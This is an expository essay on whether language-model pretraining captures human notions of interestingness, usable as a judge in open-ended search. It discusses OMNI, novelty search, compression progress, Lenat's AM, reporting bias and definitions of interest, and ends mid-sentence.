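# Whether pretraining on human text gives language models a usable model of human interestingness

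## Why a search without a fixed goal needs a judge of what is interesting

An open-ended algorithm is meant to keep producing new and interesting tasks, skills or artefacts without a final goal. In most machine learning, by contrast, a researcher writes down an objective, such as labelling photographs correctly, and the program improves its score until the score stops rising. The usual models for open-ended algorithms are natural evolution and the growth of technology, mathematics and art, all of which *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* lists as processes without one fixed goal.

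A search without a fixed goal must repeatedly choose what to try next. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) is a recent proposal to let a language model choose, on the grounds that training on human writing has already taught it what people find interesting. The failures of the alternatives help explain why someone would use a language model for this.

The choice is hard because the number of possible tasks is unlimited. In a simulated kitchen where a task is any sequence of states that the objects must pass through (apple in hand, apple on the table, fridge open), no rule caps the length of the sequence or the number of objects in it. A person can't simply write out a sensible syllabus either, because they would have to know how hard each task currently is for the agent and revise the order as it learns.

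### Learning progress and the silverware

An agent that draws tasks at random wastes nearly all of its time, since most of them are impossible or far too hard for it. Choosing tasks by learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate on a task, fixes this by having the agent practise most where that rate is changing.

In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, adapted from earlier work on the video game Minecraft, the program tests the agent at intervals and keeps two running averages of its success on each task, one that responds quickly to recent results and one that responds slowly. Once the agent has mastered a task, both averages are near the maximum, and on a task it cannot do, both are zero, so they differ only while the agent is getting better or worse. The program most often draws the tasks with the largest difference, including those where success is falling,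 so that the agent goes back to skills it is forgetting. The program also magnifies changes at low success rates, where the agent has few successes to learn from, and scales every rate against that of an agent acting at random, so that a task which often succeeds by luck is not counted as learned.

Selecting tasks by learning progress filters well for difficulty but not at all for value. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that rearranges silverware. Each new arrangement is something the agent cannot quite do yet but soon learns, and the program then sends it to another. Learning progress stays high throughout, and the agent may never do anything else.

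### Formulas for interest, and cheap ways to satisfy them

Researchers had tried for decades to define what makes something interesting. One of the best-known attempts came from Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who later helped propose OMNI. Their paper *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) starts from the observation that an objective can lead a search astray. To get out of a Chinese finger trap, for example, one has to push the fingers further in, which looks like a step away from freedom. A result like this is a stepping stone, valuable for what it later makes possible. The more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to identify the right stepping stones in advance, so Lehman and Stanley dropped the goal and rewarded results for being different, a method they called novelty search.

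It works as follows. The program describes each candidate's behaviour by a few numbers; for a robot in a maze, these are the coordinates of the spot where it ends up. It also keeps an archive, a stored record of past behaviours that were highly novel when they first appeared. A candidate x then scores its average distance from its k nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

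Here μ₁ is the nearest neighbour, μ₂ the next, and so on. Candidates with high scores reproduce, and those above a set threshold enter the archive. A two-legged robot that begins by falling over is rewarded for falling in new ways until it runs out of them, and the next new behaviour is taking a step.

In a maze full of misleading dead ends, novelty search produced a robot that reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs, while the same algorithm succeeded in 3 when it rewarded closeness to the goal. Lehman and Stanley then removed two of the outer walls, so a robot could leave the maze and wander over the empty plane outside. Novelty search solved this version in 5 of 100 runs, hardly better than the 2 of 100 for closeness to the goal. Each slightly different stopping point outside counted as new, so a robot could satisfy the formula without learning anything about mazes.

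So novelty search had relied partly on the walls to rule out uninteresting behaviours. It also relied on Lehman and Stanley's choice to compare robots by their ending positions. When they instead compared robots in the walled maze only by distance from the goal, which can treat positions on opposite sides of the maze as the same, novelty search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. Somebody has to decide which differences matter before "distance from past behaviour" means anything, and Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that the measure must fit the domain.

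Another approach starts from prediction. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) reviews nearly two decades of work on artificial curiosity. Schmidhuber's 1990 systems rewarded the agent in proportion to the error of a neural network that predicted what the agent would sense next, in the hope that a large error marks a place with something left to learn. This fails when the environment contains noise, because a screen of random static keeps the error high forever and the agent can collect its reward by watching the screen.

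From 1991 on he rewarded improvement in place of error, and the 2008 paper gives the idea a general form. An observer stores everything it has sensed and keeps trying to compress the record, that is, to find a shorter description of it. When the observer discovers a regularity the description shrinks, and the reward is the number of bits saved. Newton's law of gravity is his model case, a few symbols that shorten the description of a great many falling apples. Formally, the interestingness I of data D to an observer in state O(t) is the rate of change over time of what he calls the data's subjective beauty B, roughly how briefly the observer can describe it:

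I(D, O(t)) ~ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t

A permanently dark room scores zero because the observer has nothing left to compress, and static scores zero because the observer will never be able to compress it.

Schmidhuber's measure deals with noise and is the most carefully thought out of those described here, but it has no term for worth. He acknowledges that it has no built-in link to any outside reward, and its usefulness rests on his assumption that a better explanation of the past helps with later tasks. A thousand bits saved on a wallpaper pattern count as much as a thousand bits saved on the orbits of the planets. An agent that makes its own data could keep making small puzzles, each with a new rule to find and none leading to anything further. A strong compressor would soon stop gaining from the silverware, because it would have the general rule for placing forks. The agent also aims for the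 largest gains it can foresee, but it still measures those gains only in bits.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, formally defines a system as open-ended for a given observer if its products are both novel and learnable. They are novel if a less predictable product always lies further ahead, and learnable if a longer look at the past makes any later product easier to predict. Television static stops being novel once the observer has learned its statistics, and a television that jumps between unrelated channels is not learnable. Interest enters the definition only through the observer's loss function, the rule by which the observer scores its own predictions, so the interesting features are the ones the observer decides are useful to learn about. The definition therefore relies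 on the observer to judge what is interesting, but does not specify who or what the observer should be.

Many rules of thumb can also take the place of a single formula. Lenat (1976), in *AM*, describes a program that used such rules to explore elementary mathematics. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, such as looking at the inverse of any interesting function. Some heuristics proposed tasks, others estimated how interesting a concept was, and the program always took up the task with the best supporting reasons. It reached the natural numbers, multiplication and primes, and conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in only one way.

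AM also produced many useless concepts. Of the roughly two hundred it defined, Lenat accepted about 130 as reasonable to explore and rated about two dozen of them as significant. He called the remaining sixty or seventy "real losers". Because AM rated the operation Compose highly, it composed Compose with itself, then composed the result with itself, producing an operation that takes five other operations as input and has almost no use. It conjoined the empty set with one concept after another, got the empty set back each time, and kept giving this work top priority. It also spent time on the set of even primes, which has one member.

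Lenat added a rule that treated very regular behaviour as a sign of a probable fiasco. It stopped most of these loops, though it conflicted with another rule that kept AM on its current topic. The losing concepts eventually finished with far lower scores than the winners and received about half as many tasks, but by then AM had already spent time on them. Adding a rule like this also requires a person who has watched the program fail. Lenat and Brown later argued in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM was ultimately limited by its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up.

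### Handing the judgement to a language model

Zhang and colleagues consider such failures typical. A search that optimises a hand-written measure of interest tends to end up with whatever fits the measure, an example of Goodhart's law, and they doubt that anyone will write a satisfactory one. But people recognise dull tasks easily enough without being able to define dullness. Zhang and colleagues propose borrowing that ability from foundation models, mostly language models, which developers train on broad data and then reuse for many tasks.

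Developers train language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of a word, across a very large body of mostly human text. No one marks passages as interesting or boring, so the model learns anything it does about interest because it helps predict what people write next. In post-training, developers change how the model answers by training it further on instructions, on human preferences between answers, or on tasks whose solutions a program can check. A user then steers the finished model with a prompt, a text for it to respond to, which sometimes includes a few worked examples.

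If a model that has been pretrained and then tuned judges interest well, either stage could be the reason. Zhang and colleagues attribute the model's knowledge of what is interesting to pretraining. They treat further tuning on human ratings of interest as a later refinement, useful for adapting the judge to a particular field or correcting its mistakes.

"Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness" proposes prompting a foundation model to judge which candidate tasks are interesting, then training the agent mainly on tasks that pass this judgement and also show learning progress. The paper calls a foundation model used this way a model of interestingness. It argues that foundation models can make these judgements because they "already internalize human concepts of interestingness" from training on human-generated data, in which people naturally write about what interests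 or bores them.

In the simplest version, the prompt contains an instruction to help the agent learn as many "interestingly different" skills as possible, a description of the environment, the tasks the agent already does well, and the candidate tasks. The list of tasks done well serves as the archive. Each candidate still has to differ from what is on record, but no one has to supply a distance formula or decide beforehand how much difference is enough.

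Hughes and colleagues base their case for open-ended AI partly on this claim. They write that foundation models "capture human notions of interestingness" because the models are trained on human data, and they cite OMNI. Later systems use the same kind of judge in their own search loops.

### What would make the judge usable

A search needs a judge that picks better for its purpose than chance or a simple formula would, but the judge's account of human interest can be imperfect.

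Lenat's experiments with AM give some idea of how much it can help to choose tasks better than chance. When he changed AM to pick at random among the top twenty tasks on its list instead of taking the first, its major discoveries took about three times as much computing time. He then made AM keep every task its rules had ever generated, give all concepts the same initial worth, and draw from the whole list at random, and it slowed down by at least a couple of orders of magnitude. This is only one program, and Lenat himself decided what counted as a major discovery. Still, most of the benefit seems to have come from roughly separating plausible tasks from hopeless ones, and much less from ranking the plausible ones exactly.

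A simple formula is a harder baseline for a language model to beat. To stop an agent from repeating similar silverware tasks, a programmer could add one line of code that skips any task differing from a finished one only in a number or an object's position. If a language model guides the search no better than that line, its pretraining has added nothing that this particular search needed, even if its explanations sound sensible. A model that only matched the line could still be useful if it did so across many environments without needing a new line for each.

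The kind of judge a search needs depends on its purpose. An agent in a toy kitchen mostly needs someone to reject repeats, which almost any adult could do. Judging research is harder, as AM's record shows. Both of its big discoveries began with concepts that Lenat thought were not really interesting. He disliked the time it spent on numbers with unusually many divisors, because he "knew" that primes were infinitely more valuable, yet AM noticed a regularity in how those numbers factor, which the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had found in 1915. He was also unhappy when AM tried to apply Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, to geometry. AM found that any angle up to 180 degrees is, to within one degree, the sum of two angles whose sizes are prime numbers. Lenat counted about twenty times as many moments of "stupid misdirection" as these two moments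 of insight, so a judge with his taste would have prevented some forty bad detours but also both discoveries.

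## Four things that "interesting" can mean

Whether AM's numbers with unusually many divisors were interesting depends on what "interesting" means. They differed from what AM had already looked at. Lenat did not care for them and would have spent the computer's time on primes instead. They later led to further mathematics.

A task or an idea can be interesting in four senses. Non-redundancy is whether it differs enough from what the searcher has already done. Stated interest is what people say about it or how they rate it. Pursuit is whether people choose to work on it. Fruitfulness is how much it turns out to lead to. The claim that a language model has learned what humans find interesting could refer to any of these, and each would need different data to support it.

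### Non-redundancy

Non-redundancy is the weakest sense. Given an archive A, a distance measure d and a threshold θ, a candidate x is non-redundant if

d(x, a) > θ for every a in A

Whether a task is non-redundant depends on the archive of past tasks, the distance measure and the threshold. The choice of distance matters most, as Lehman and Stanley found when a poor one spoiled their maze runs. Once all three are fixed, a program can work out the answer before anyone attempts the task, so non-redundancy is the easiest sense of "interesting" to test. The test needs a record of past tasks and either a formula or people's judgements of whether two tasks differ in a way that matters.

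Hughes and colleagues replace the distance with an observer's predictions, so their definition of open-endedness depends on the observer. They imagine a system that keeps designing new aircraft. A mouse could find every design new but would never understand the principles behind them. An aerospace engineering student would find the designs new and learn from them. A superintelligent alien who already knew a great deal about aircraft would understand them all and might find nothing new. The system is therefore open-ended only for the student. The definition allows any observer, but Hughes and colleagues prioritize humans because they want systems to make things that people value.

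A system can also stop being open-ended because of the observer's limits. Hughes and colleagues describe someone who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles and eventually forgets the early ones. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find an article on the chain rule harder, so having read more articles no longer helps. Sometimes the limit is in the system. Observers of AdA, an agent that learns from a huge set of tasks in a simulated 3D world, see new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty levels off.

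Hughes and colleagues also require the observer to fix the rule for scoring predictions before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise an observer could throw away the system's products, make up new and learnable ones, and give the system credit for them.

Their definition requires learnability as well as difference, but it still concerns only what an observer can predict. An endless series of increasingly tricky crosswords might satisfy it for a keen solver without leading to anything outside crosswords.

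### Stated interest

A person's stated interest in an item is whatever they say it is, and they can usually report it as soon as they encounter the item. Researchers measure it from rating scales, surveys, and what people write unprompted.

Most emotion researchers count interest as an emotion, although Paul Ekman, a leading theorist of the basic emotions, called it a cognitive state of focused attention. The psychologist Paul Silvia explains interest with two appraisals, which are quick, often unnoticed evaluations of an event. The person judges how new and complex the thing is and whether they can cope with it, which for a picture or a text mostly means understanding it. Something is interesting if it is new and neither too hard nor too easy to understand. This is close to the definition by Hughes and colleagues, except that novelty and learnability are now things the person feels.

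Dukes, Audrin and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing competing characterizations suggests there might be more than one type of interest*, tested Silvia's account against a larger one that adds how pleasant the thing is, how much it matters for the person's goals, and whether it breaks social or personal norms. In their four studies, 66 people read ten passages from a popular book about relationships, 389 rated a film or an ice-hockey match as they were leaving it, 41 kept a week's diary of things that had interested them, and 496 described a recent interesting event online.

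The five-appraisal model fitted better than Silvia's two-appraisal model in every study. With all five appraisals in the model, relevance to the person's goals always predicted interest. Novelty never predicted higher interest, and among the readers it was associated with lower interest. In the online study, Silvia's two appraisals explained less than 1% of the variation in interest, compared with 18% for all five.

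Novelty may still be important. People in the diary and online studies reported only things that had already interested them, so the data leave out the dull, familiar events where a lack of novelty might have shown. The online study also measured interest only roughly, by asking how intense the emotion was. The result for goals is harder to explain away, because it also held for passages the researchers had chosen. It means nobody can fully judge how interesting something is without knowing the goals of the person encountering it.

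Dukes and colleagues also looked for groups of events with similar patterns of appraisal. The diary data suggested about three kinds of interest, which they tentatively describe as the interest of meeting a challenge, such as a sudoku, the interest of learning, as in a documentary, and a morbid interest, like that of drivers who slow down to look at a crash. The online data suggested two, and the researchers do not claim to have settled the number. People call the morbid kind interesting too, though someone building an open-ended system presumably wants very little of it.

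The best-known account of what makes ideas interesting is Davis's *That's Interesting!* (1971), which argues that a theory interests people when it denies something they take for granted. His examples come mostly from sociology. In one, Tocqueville's readers assumed that people want revolution less as their standard of living rises, but Tocqueville claimed that they want it more. Davis sorted such claims into twelve types, all fitting the pattern "what seems to be X is in reality non-X".

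On this account, a claim can fail to interest people in three ways. They call it obvious if it confirms what they believe, irrelevant if it has nothing to do with what they believe, and absurd if it denies everything they believe. Roughly, an obvious claim lacks novelty, an irrelevant one has no bearing on the listener's concerns, and an absurd one is more than the listener can take in. Davis also requires a theory to bear on what its audience is doing, so interest again depends partly on goals.

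Davis's evidence is informal. He counted a theory as interesting if it was widely circulated, and he did not check whether forgotten theories denied their audience's assumptions just as often. He offers the essay as a starting point and suggests surveying sociologists for their five favourite propositions. He admits that the more systematic he made his list of types, the less interesting it became.

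He is more convincing on why audiences disagree. A discipline begins by denying some piece of common sense, and its members come to take the denial for granted. A new claim that contradicts the discipline will excite the experts, but outsiders may find it obvious because they never stopped believing it. Students can find a field's classics dull because they never held the assumptions those works overturned.

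"Human interestingness" is a distribution over people. Let s(i, x) be the rating that person i gives item x. There is no single score for x until someone chooses whose ratings to count and how to combine them. On a seven-point scale, an item that half the raters score 7 and the other half score 1 has the same average as one that everybody scores 4, but a search for things that somebody will love should favor the first.

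In the reading study by Dukes and colleagues, differences between readers accounted for about forty times as much variance in interest as differences between passages, after allowing for Silvia's two appraisals. That ratio probably overstates how much the reader matters, because all ten passages came from one book and some people give higher ratings than others. Still, the choice of population could easily change which items rank as most interesting.

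### Pursuit

Pursuit is what people choose to work on. A person can find many things interesting, but working on one means not working on another, so the choice depends on money, skills, equipment and the alternatives as well as taste. Whoever allocates the effort makes that choice, and an observer can know it once it is made, before any results are in. The data are records of the projects people start, the grants they apply for and the hours they spend.

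In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished pursuing a theory from accepting it. A physicist may spend years on a theory she doubts because its problems look tractable, and may accept another without wanting to work on it. *Rationally Warranted Promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) starts from this distinction and treats the choice of what to pursue as an economic problem. The choice can be very expensive. Fischer's *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* uses particle colliders as a case study because a decision to build one can affect research agendas for several decades.

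What people pursue can differ from what is worth pursuing. People also choose topics because a supervisor suggested them or a grant was available. A model trained to predict researchers' choices would learn these reasons along with the good ones.

Researchers have to decide whether to pursue a new research programme before anyone has developed it, when it cannot yet have had much success. *What Should We Do in Science?*, an essay on "pursuitworthiness", gives this as the reason most people would reject the view that a direction was worth pursuing if it succeeded.

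### Fruitfulness

How fruitful a direction is depends on what it eventually leads to, so any judgment is provisional, because a result that has led nowhere in fifty years may still lead somewhere. In a simulated environment, a researcher can sometimes measure fruitfulness directly by checking which later skills an agent can't learn without an earlier one. For research, people usually fall back on citations or on tracing later results back to the work they built on.

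The philosopher Chris Haufe's 2024 book *Fruitfulness* defines fruitfulness more exactly, as "the unexpected production of multiple families of solvable problems" (quoted in Schindler and Duerr's 2025 critical review, *Chris Haufe's Fruitfulness*). One of his examples is Newton's celestial mechanics, which worked for elliptical orbits and then for orbits shaped like the other conic sections.

Haufe wants to solve what he calls the puzzle of promise, which he takes from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn. Researchers have already solved many problems with an established framework but not with a new one, so it is unclear why anyone should back the new one. Haufe answers that an early result, however limited, can show researchers how to set up other problems so that they can solve them. He thinks researchers can judge more or less at once whether an analogy is suited to guiding their work, and that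 its validity is largely a matter of agreement among them.

Schindler and Duerr object that Haufe says very little about what makes a problem solvable or how to get a theory that works. They also think a framework's early successes give scientists a reason to expect more, which Haufe at least partly denies. If Haufe is right, a language model would mostly need the experts' shared sense to judge ideas well, and that sense might leave traces in what they write. If his reviewers are right, the model would also need information about what has worked.

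Long citation records show how far early attention can be from later importance. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, studied about 22 million papers from more than a century. They wanted to find "sleeping beauties", papers that people ignore for years and then suddenly cite heavily. For each paper they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its peak year, and added up how far the real count fell below the line in between:

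B = Σ (ℓ(t) − c(t)) / max(1, c(t)), summed from year 0 to the peak year

Here c(t) is the number of citations in year t after publication and ℓ(t) is the height of the line in that year. A paper scores zero if its citations rise steadily and gets a high score if they stay flat for a long time before a sharp peak. Dividing by c(t) makes each early citation lower the score further.

The scores form a continuous range, with no natural gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Earlier researchers had used fixed thresholds and concluded that sleeping beauties were rare. Glänzel and Garfield, for example, found that about 1.3 papers in 10,000 went from initial neglect to many citations, as cited in *Identifying "hot papers" and papers with "delayed recognition" in large-scale datasets*. The findings are compatible, since a threshold catches only extreme cases and Ke and colleagues also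 count milder ones. Even in Ke and colleagues' data, the vast majority of papers have low scores and peak early.

Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80% got at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their own field. Many of these papers evidently needed readers from other fields. But Ke and colleagues could only find papers that eventually drew attention, so their work doesn't show how many ignored papers deserved to be ignored. A judge looking for neglected ideas would also have to reject those papers.

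### Hard cases

Ke and colleagues list Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on whether quantum mechanics gives a complete description of physical reality among their top fifteen sleeping beauties, and date its awakening to 1994. According to Physics Today's *kissed by a prince* (2015), the paper lay dormant for half a century until experimenters could test its claims. Its low citation counts show that few physicists built on it, but not that they found the question dull, since a reader in 1950 could have been fascinated by it and had no experiment to run.

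A startling finding that other laboratories later fail to reproduce has nearly the opposite profile. It may score well on Davis's test by denying what everybody assumed, and Davis points out that a theory can stay interesting even after someone refutes it. Other researchers may rush to build on the finding. Citation counts could then make it look fruitful, because they include papers that try to extend an effect that isn't there. If fruitfulness means results that hold up, the finding scores low, apart from whatever people learn from the failure. Haufe's definition is less strict, since he allows that a way of setting up problems can succeed without resting on real relations in the world.

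Some papers that attract attention late contain dull tools or datasets. In 1958 Hummers and Offeman published a method for preparing graphitic oxide, and Ke and colleagues date the start of its surge in citations to 2007. In 1977 the anthropologist Wayne Zachary published a study of conflict in a small group, which included a map of its social network. According to Ke and colleagues, hardly anyone noticed the paper for about thirty years, until Girvan and Newman used the network to test methods for finding communities in graphs. The network then became a standard benchmark. Davis's theory hardly applies to such work, because he confined it to claims about the world, and a recipe doesn't deny anyone's assumptions.

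Random noise produces a new pattern every time, so any formula that compares exact patterns will always rate it as non-redundant. The kind of observer that Hughes and colleagues describe, however, soon stops finding it new. The two ways of measuring non-redundancy therefore give different results for noise, but it scores zero on the other three senses.

| Case | Non-redundancy | Stated interest | Pursuit | Fruitfulness |
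|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, 1935 | High | Unclear from citations | Low for decades | High |
| Striking finding that fails to replicate | High | High | Often high at first | Low, though citations may suggest otherwise |
| Graphitic oxide method, 1958; Zachary's network, 1977 | Moderate | Probably low at first | Low for decades | High |
| Random noise | High by exact comparison, low for an observer who learns | None | None | None |

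Some entries are guesses because nobody surveyed chemists in 1958 about how interesting they found the new method. Historical records show what people cited much better than what they found interesting, so a researcher who wants to test stated interest usually has to collect new ratings.

### Where OMNI's definition fits

Zhang and colleagues say that interesting means, roughly, "worthwhile to learn and sufficiently novel". "Sufficiently novel" means non-redundant, but "worthwhile" could be any of the other three. Their argument for the language model starts from stated interest, because it relies on what people write. The model is supposed to suggest what humans would typically find interesting to learn next, which leaves out the minority who would love something else. They also write that people often have an intuition for what might be useful "much later", which is a claim about fruitfulness.

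In Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft used as one of the test environments, the boring tasks are numerical repeats of the interesting ones, such as collecting two to ten pieces of wood instead of one. A model that avoids them shows that it recognises repeats. But even a redundant task can be fruitful here. Some of Crafter's harder tasks require an agent to complete an easier one several times first, so practice at collecting several pieces of wood could be useful later.

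Zhang and colleagues compare people's sense of worth and novelty to the American judge Potter Stewart's remark "I know it when I see it". The comparison is a fair defence of stated interest, because people do know whether something interests them when they see it. It is a much weaker defence of fruitfulness, because the evidence of fruitfulness doesn't exist yet when they look.

The four senses surely overlap. People tend to find repeats boring, they often work on what interests them, and nothing produces results unless somebody works on it. In a toy kitchen the overlap may be nearly complete. But how well success on one sense predicts success on another is an empirical question, and the answer can change with the setting.

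A model that rejects repeats may have learned nothing about people, since one line of code could do much the same. A model that matches people's ratings has learned what they say is interesting, but their ratings leave out cost, skill and whether the necessary equipment exists. A model that predicts researchers' choices has learned something about those constraints too, as well as about researchers' fashions and funding.

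It is particularly easy to mistake a model that can only predict which topics people will pursue for one that can predict which will be fruitful. The mistake could last for years, because when many people choose a topic, they write many papers and cite one another, while a neglected topic collects few citations whether or not it was any good.

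## The argument that pretraining captures human interest

The case for using a pretrained model as a judge sounds simple. People write about what interests or bores them, the model trains on that writing, and so the model knows what interests people. Zhang and colleagues give it in about that much space. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Human text records what people found worth their attention.
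2. Learning to predict the next token extracts that record in a general form.
3. What the model has extracted survives post-training, and a prompt can call it up.
4. The model's judgement carries over to cases that no text describes.
5. What people find interesting is a good guide to what to explore.

If the first three premises hold, a developer would have a model that can identify fairly well what people say is interesting. A search also needs the model's judgement to carry over to new cases, and it needs human interest to be a good predictor of fruitfulness. The editor of a gossip magazine, for example, knows very well what interests people but would probably be a poor choice to select a laboratory's experiments. Whether the model's judgement carries over can only be tested once a search has run long enough to leave familiar ground. Both requirements need separate evidence, which comes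 later. Researchers have already gathered a fair amount of evidence on the first three premises, though most of them were studying something else.

### How interest gets into text

People express interest most plainly in explicit verdicts, as when a reader complains that a novel drags after its second chapter. Reviews often include a score, and on many sites other readers vote the reviews up or down. People also show what interests them by retelling some things and not others. A historian quotes one letter out of a thousand, and a good anecdote turns up in one speech after another. The largest record of interest is probably the choice of what to write about, since nearly every page exists because somebody thought its subject worth the trouble.

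These traces measure different things. A verdict is a statement of interest. Choosing a topic to write about is closer to pursuing an interest, because writing takes time, but people also choose topics for other reasons. A school essay on photosynthesis mostly reflects the syllabus, and a product page reflects what the seller hopes to sell. Votes help a model only if developers keep the vote count with the text when they collect it.

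In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) measured reporting bias, the gap between reality and its description that arises because people choose what to write about. They counted phrases in roughly a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appears almost four times as often as "breathed", and writers describe people as late about fifteen times as often as on time. They mention somebody's eyes some 390 times for every mention of a spleen. Lenat encountered the same bias in Cyc, the hand-built database of everyday knowledge that he worked on after AM. Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 must have been famous, because its records from that period included only famous people.

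Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to two habits. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, so they leave out what the listener already knows or can work out. Speakers also prefer to tell people what they are likely to care about. Someone reporting a forest fire will therefore count the houses destroyed and the people hurt but leave out the chipmunks, though they would mention the loss of a rare species. Being unusual isn't enough to get something reported. A scratch on the left bicep may be rarer than a pregnancy, but hardly anyone would report it.

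Writers tend to record what is both out of the ordinary and of some value to the reader. This is nearly the same as Zhang and colleagues' rough definition of interesting, "worthwhile to learn and sufficiently novel", and it is the best support for their first premise. Writers apply something like that filter to everything they write, including text that never uses the word "interesting".

A simple formula shows what a learner would have to do to recover the filter. Let f(x) be how often x happens and w(x) the chance that somebody who comes across x writes about it. Then the number of mentions n(x) is roughly proportional to the product:

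n(x) ∝ f(x) × w(x)

The signal of interest is w, the number of mentions per event, but a text contains only n, the number of mentions. For crashes, we also have counts of f, the number of events. In 2006 there were 101,474 motorcycle crashes in the United States and 83 crashes involving planes. Gordon and Van Durme found about 269,000 mentions of motorcycle crashes and 604,000 of plane crashes, or under 3 mentions per motorcycle crash and over 7,000 per plane crash. These ratios are very rough because the web text also covers other years and countries, but that can't explain such a large difference. Without the accident statistics, a learner would see only that writers mention plane crashes about twice as often, and couldn't tell how much of this comes from interest and how much from the number of crashes.

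Gordon and Van Durme wanted to estimate f and treated w as a nuisance, but they point out that the distortion could be useful. A program that learns that John is a person could infer that he certainly has skin cells, or that he probably has a job, which is a better thing to think about next. Text frequencies favour the inference about the job. Ten years later, OMNI used the same idea on a larger scale.

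### The analogy with common sense

To separate w from f, a model needs common sense about how the world usually is, which people rarely write down. Supporters of the premise can argue that language models have still learned a good deal of common sense from text, so they should learn interest more easily, because people state it all the time. Zhang and colleagues describe OMNI as using a model's commonsense knowledge to select tasks.

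The colours of ordinary objects are a good test of the first half of this argument. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana", because writers mention a banana's colour mainly when it isn't yellow. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 objects appears in each of eleven colours, and compared the answers with the predictions of 14 language models trained only on text. The predictions were closer to the skewed colour frequencies in text than to the crowdworkers' answers. For objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, the best models named that colour about 43% of the time, and counting phrases in the books did equally well.

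Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test with larger models, of up to 540 billion parameters. After seeing five worked examples, Google's PaLM named the colour of single-coloured objects correctly 81% of the time, and the largest GPT-3 model, Davinci, 82%. Zhang and colleagues also name Davinci as the judge in their Crafter experiments. Larger versions of PaLM gave answers further from the phrase counts and closer to human judgement. Liu and colleagues note that they couldn't check the models' training data, and that the larger models may have remembered longer passages that do give the usual colour. Even so, their result contradicts the simple objection that a model trained on text can only repeat what the text says most often.

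Scale doesn't always help, however. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which learn from pictures with captions. People who caption a photograph seldom count the objects in it, say what is to the left of what, mention what is absent, or describe what happened beforehand. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only about 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a set of about two billion, contain real information about spatial position. Open-source models scored 54 points below humans on average on tests of these skills, and neither more data nor larger models closed the gap. Asking annotators specifically for the missing information did help.

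Kamath and colleagues also explain why colour is easier. Black shoes and a black horse have the same colour, so a model can learn "black" from either. The moment before a football match looks nothing like the moment before an exam, so a model learns less from each example of "before". Dullness is probably more like "before" than like "black". A boring task in Crafter, a boring theorem and a boring dinner party have little in common, and each is boring because of how it relates to what somebody has already seen and what they want. This is a guess, because it extrapolates from picture captions to prose, which is far richer, but it suggests that success with bananas is weak evidence that a model understands boredom.

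Some information about boredom does get into text indirectly. Gordon and Van Durme list several constructions that reveal what a writer takes for granted. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" shows that dropped glasses usually break, and "both my legs hurt" shows that people have two legs. Similarly, a critic who praises "a surprisingly gripping history of concrete" reveals that histories of concrete don't usually grip anyone. Shwartz and Choi (2020) found that pretrained models do use clues of this general kind. The models judged frequent but unspoken actions and outcomes better than the raw text would allow. But they also overestimated how plausible very rare events are, making the bias in their training text worse. The second finding is worrying for a model of interestingness, because a model that overestimates how common plane crashes are also misjudges how remarkable they are.

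Clues like the critic's exist only for subjects that someone bothered to write about, and most of the options in an open-ended search are not among them. For example, nobody writes about moving a fork two centimetres to the left, so a model has to infer that this is dull partly from the lack of any mention. But an idea may go unmentioned because it is too obvious, like breathing, because it is too trivial, like the scratch on the bicep, or because nobody has thought of it yet. A model that treats unmentioned ideas as dull would therefore reject new ideas too. This could matter a great deal in research, but it hardly matters in a toy kitchen, where a general bias against repetition will rule out most of the fork moves.

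People also write less about failure than about success. Most races have at least as many losers as winners, yet "won the race" appears more than six times as often as "lost the race" in Gordon and Van Durme's counts, and neutral phrases such as "entered the race" don't make up the difference. Even for the Academy Awards, where a nomination is an honour, people wrote about winning more than three times as often as about being nominated. A failed research project probably leaves less trace than a lost race, because no results table records it. The literature a model is trained on therefore contains many ideas that sounded exciting and worked, and far fewer that sounded just as exciting and didn't. The model can learn from this what an exciting idea sounds like, but it would need more of the failures to learn which exciting ideas to distrust.

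The analogy supports the premise only in part. Text contains many examples of what people found remarkable, and large models can recover some of the ordinary background that makes those things remarkable. But text contains much less about dull options, which are the majority and most of what a search has to reject.

### What predicting the next word can teach

The second premise says that pretraining turns this record into something general. Before each token of a text, the model assigns a probability to everything that could come next, and its loss on the text is

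L = −Σ log₂ p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

where wₜ is the token that actually came at position t. A token that the model was sure of adds nothing to the loss, and one that it thought unlikely adds a lot. Training adjusts the model to make the total smaller.

Suppose the model reads a short passage about a loaf of bread that someone left on a counter for ten days. The crust went hard, the inside dried out, and mould grew everywhere except under the paper label. The next words are "The surprising thing is", and the model has to say what follows. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that writers always go on to mention either the hard crust or the clean patch under the label, and that 95 times in 100 they mention the label. A model that knows only the topic can't choose between the two, since both have just come up. It gives each of them a probability of one half, which costs 1 bit every time. A model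 that has learned the right proportions pays

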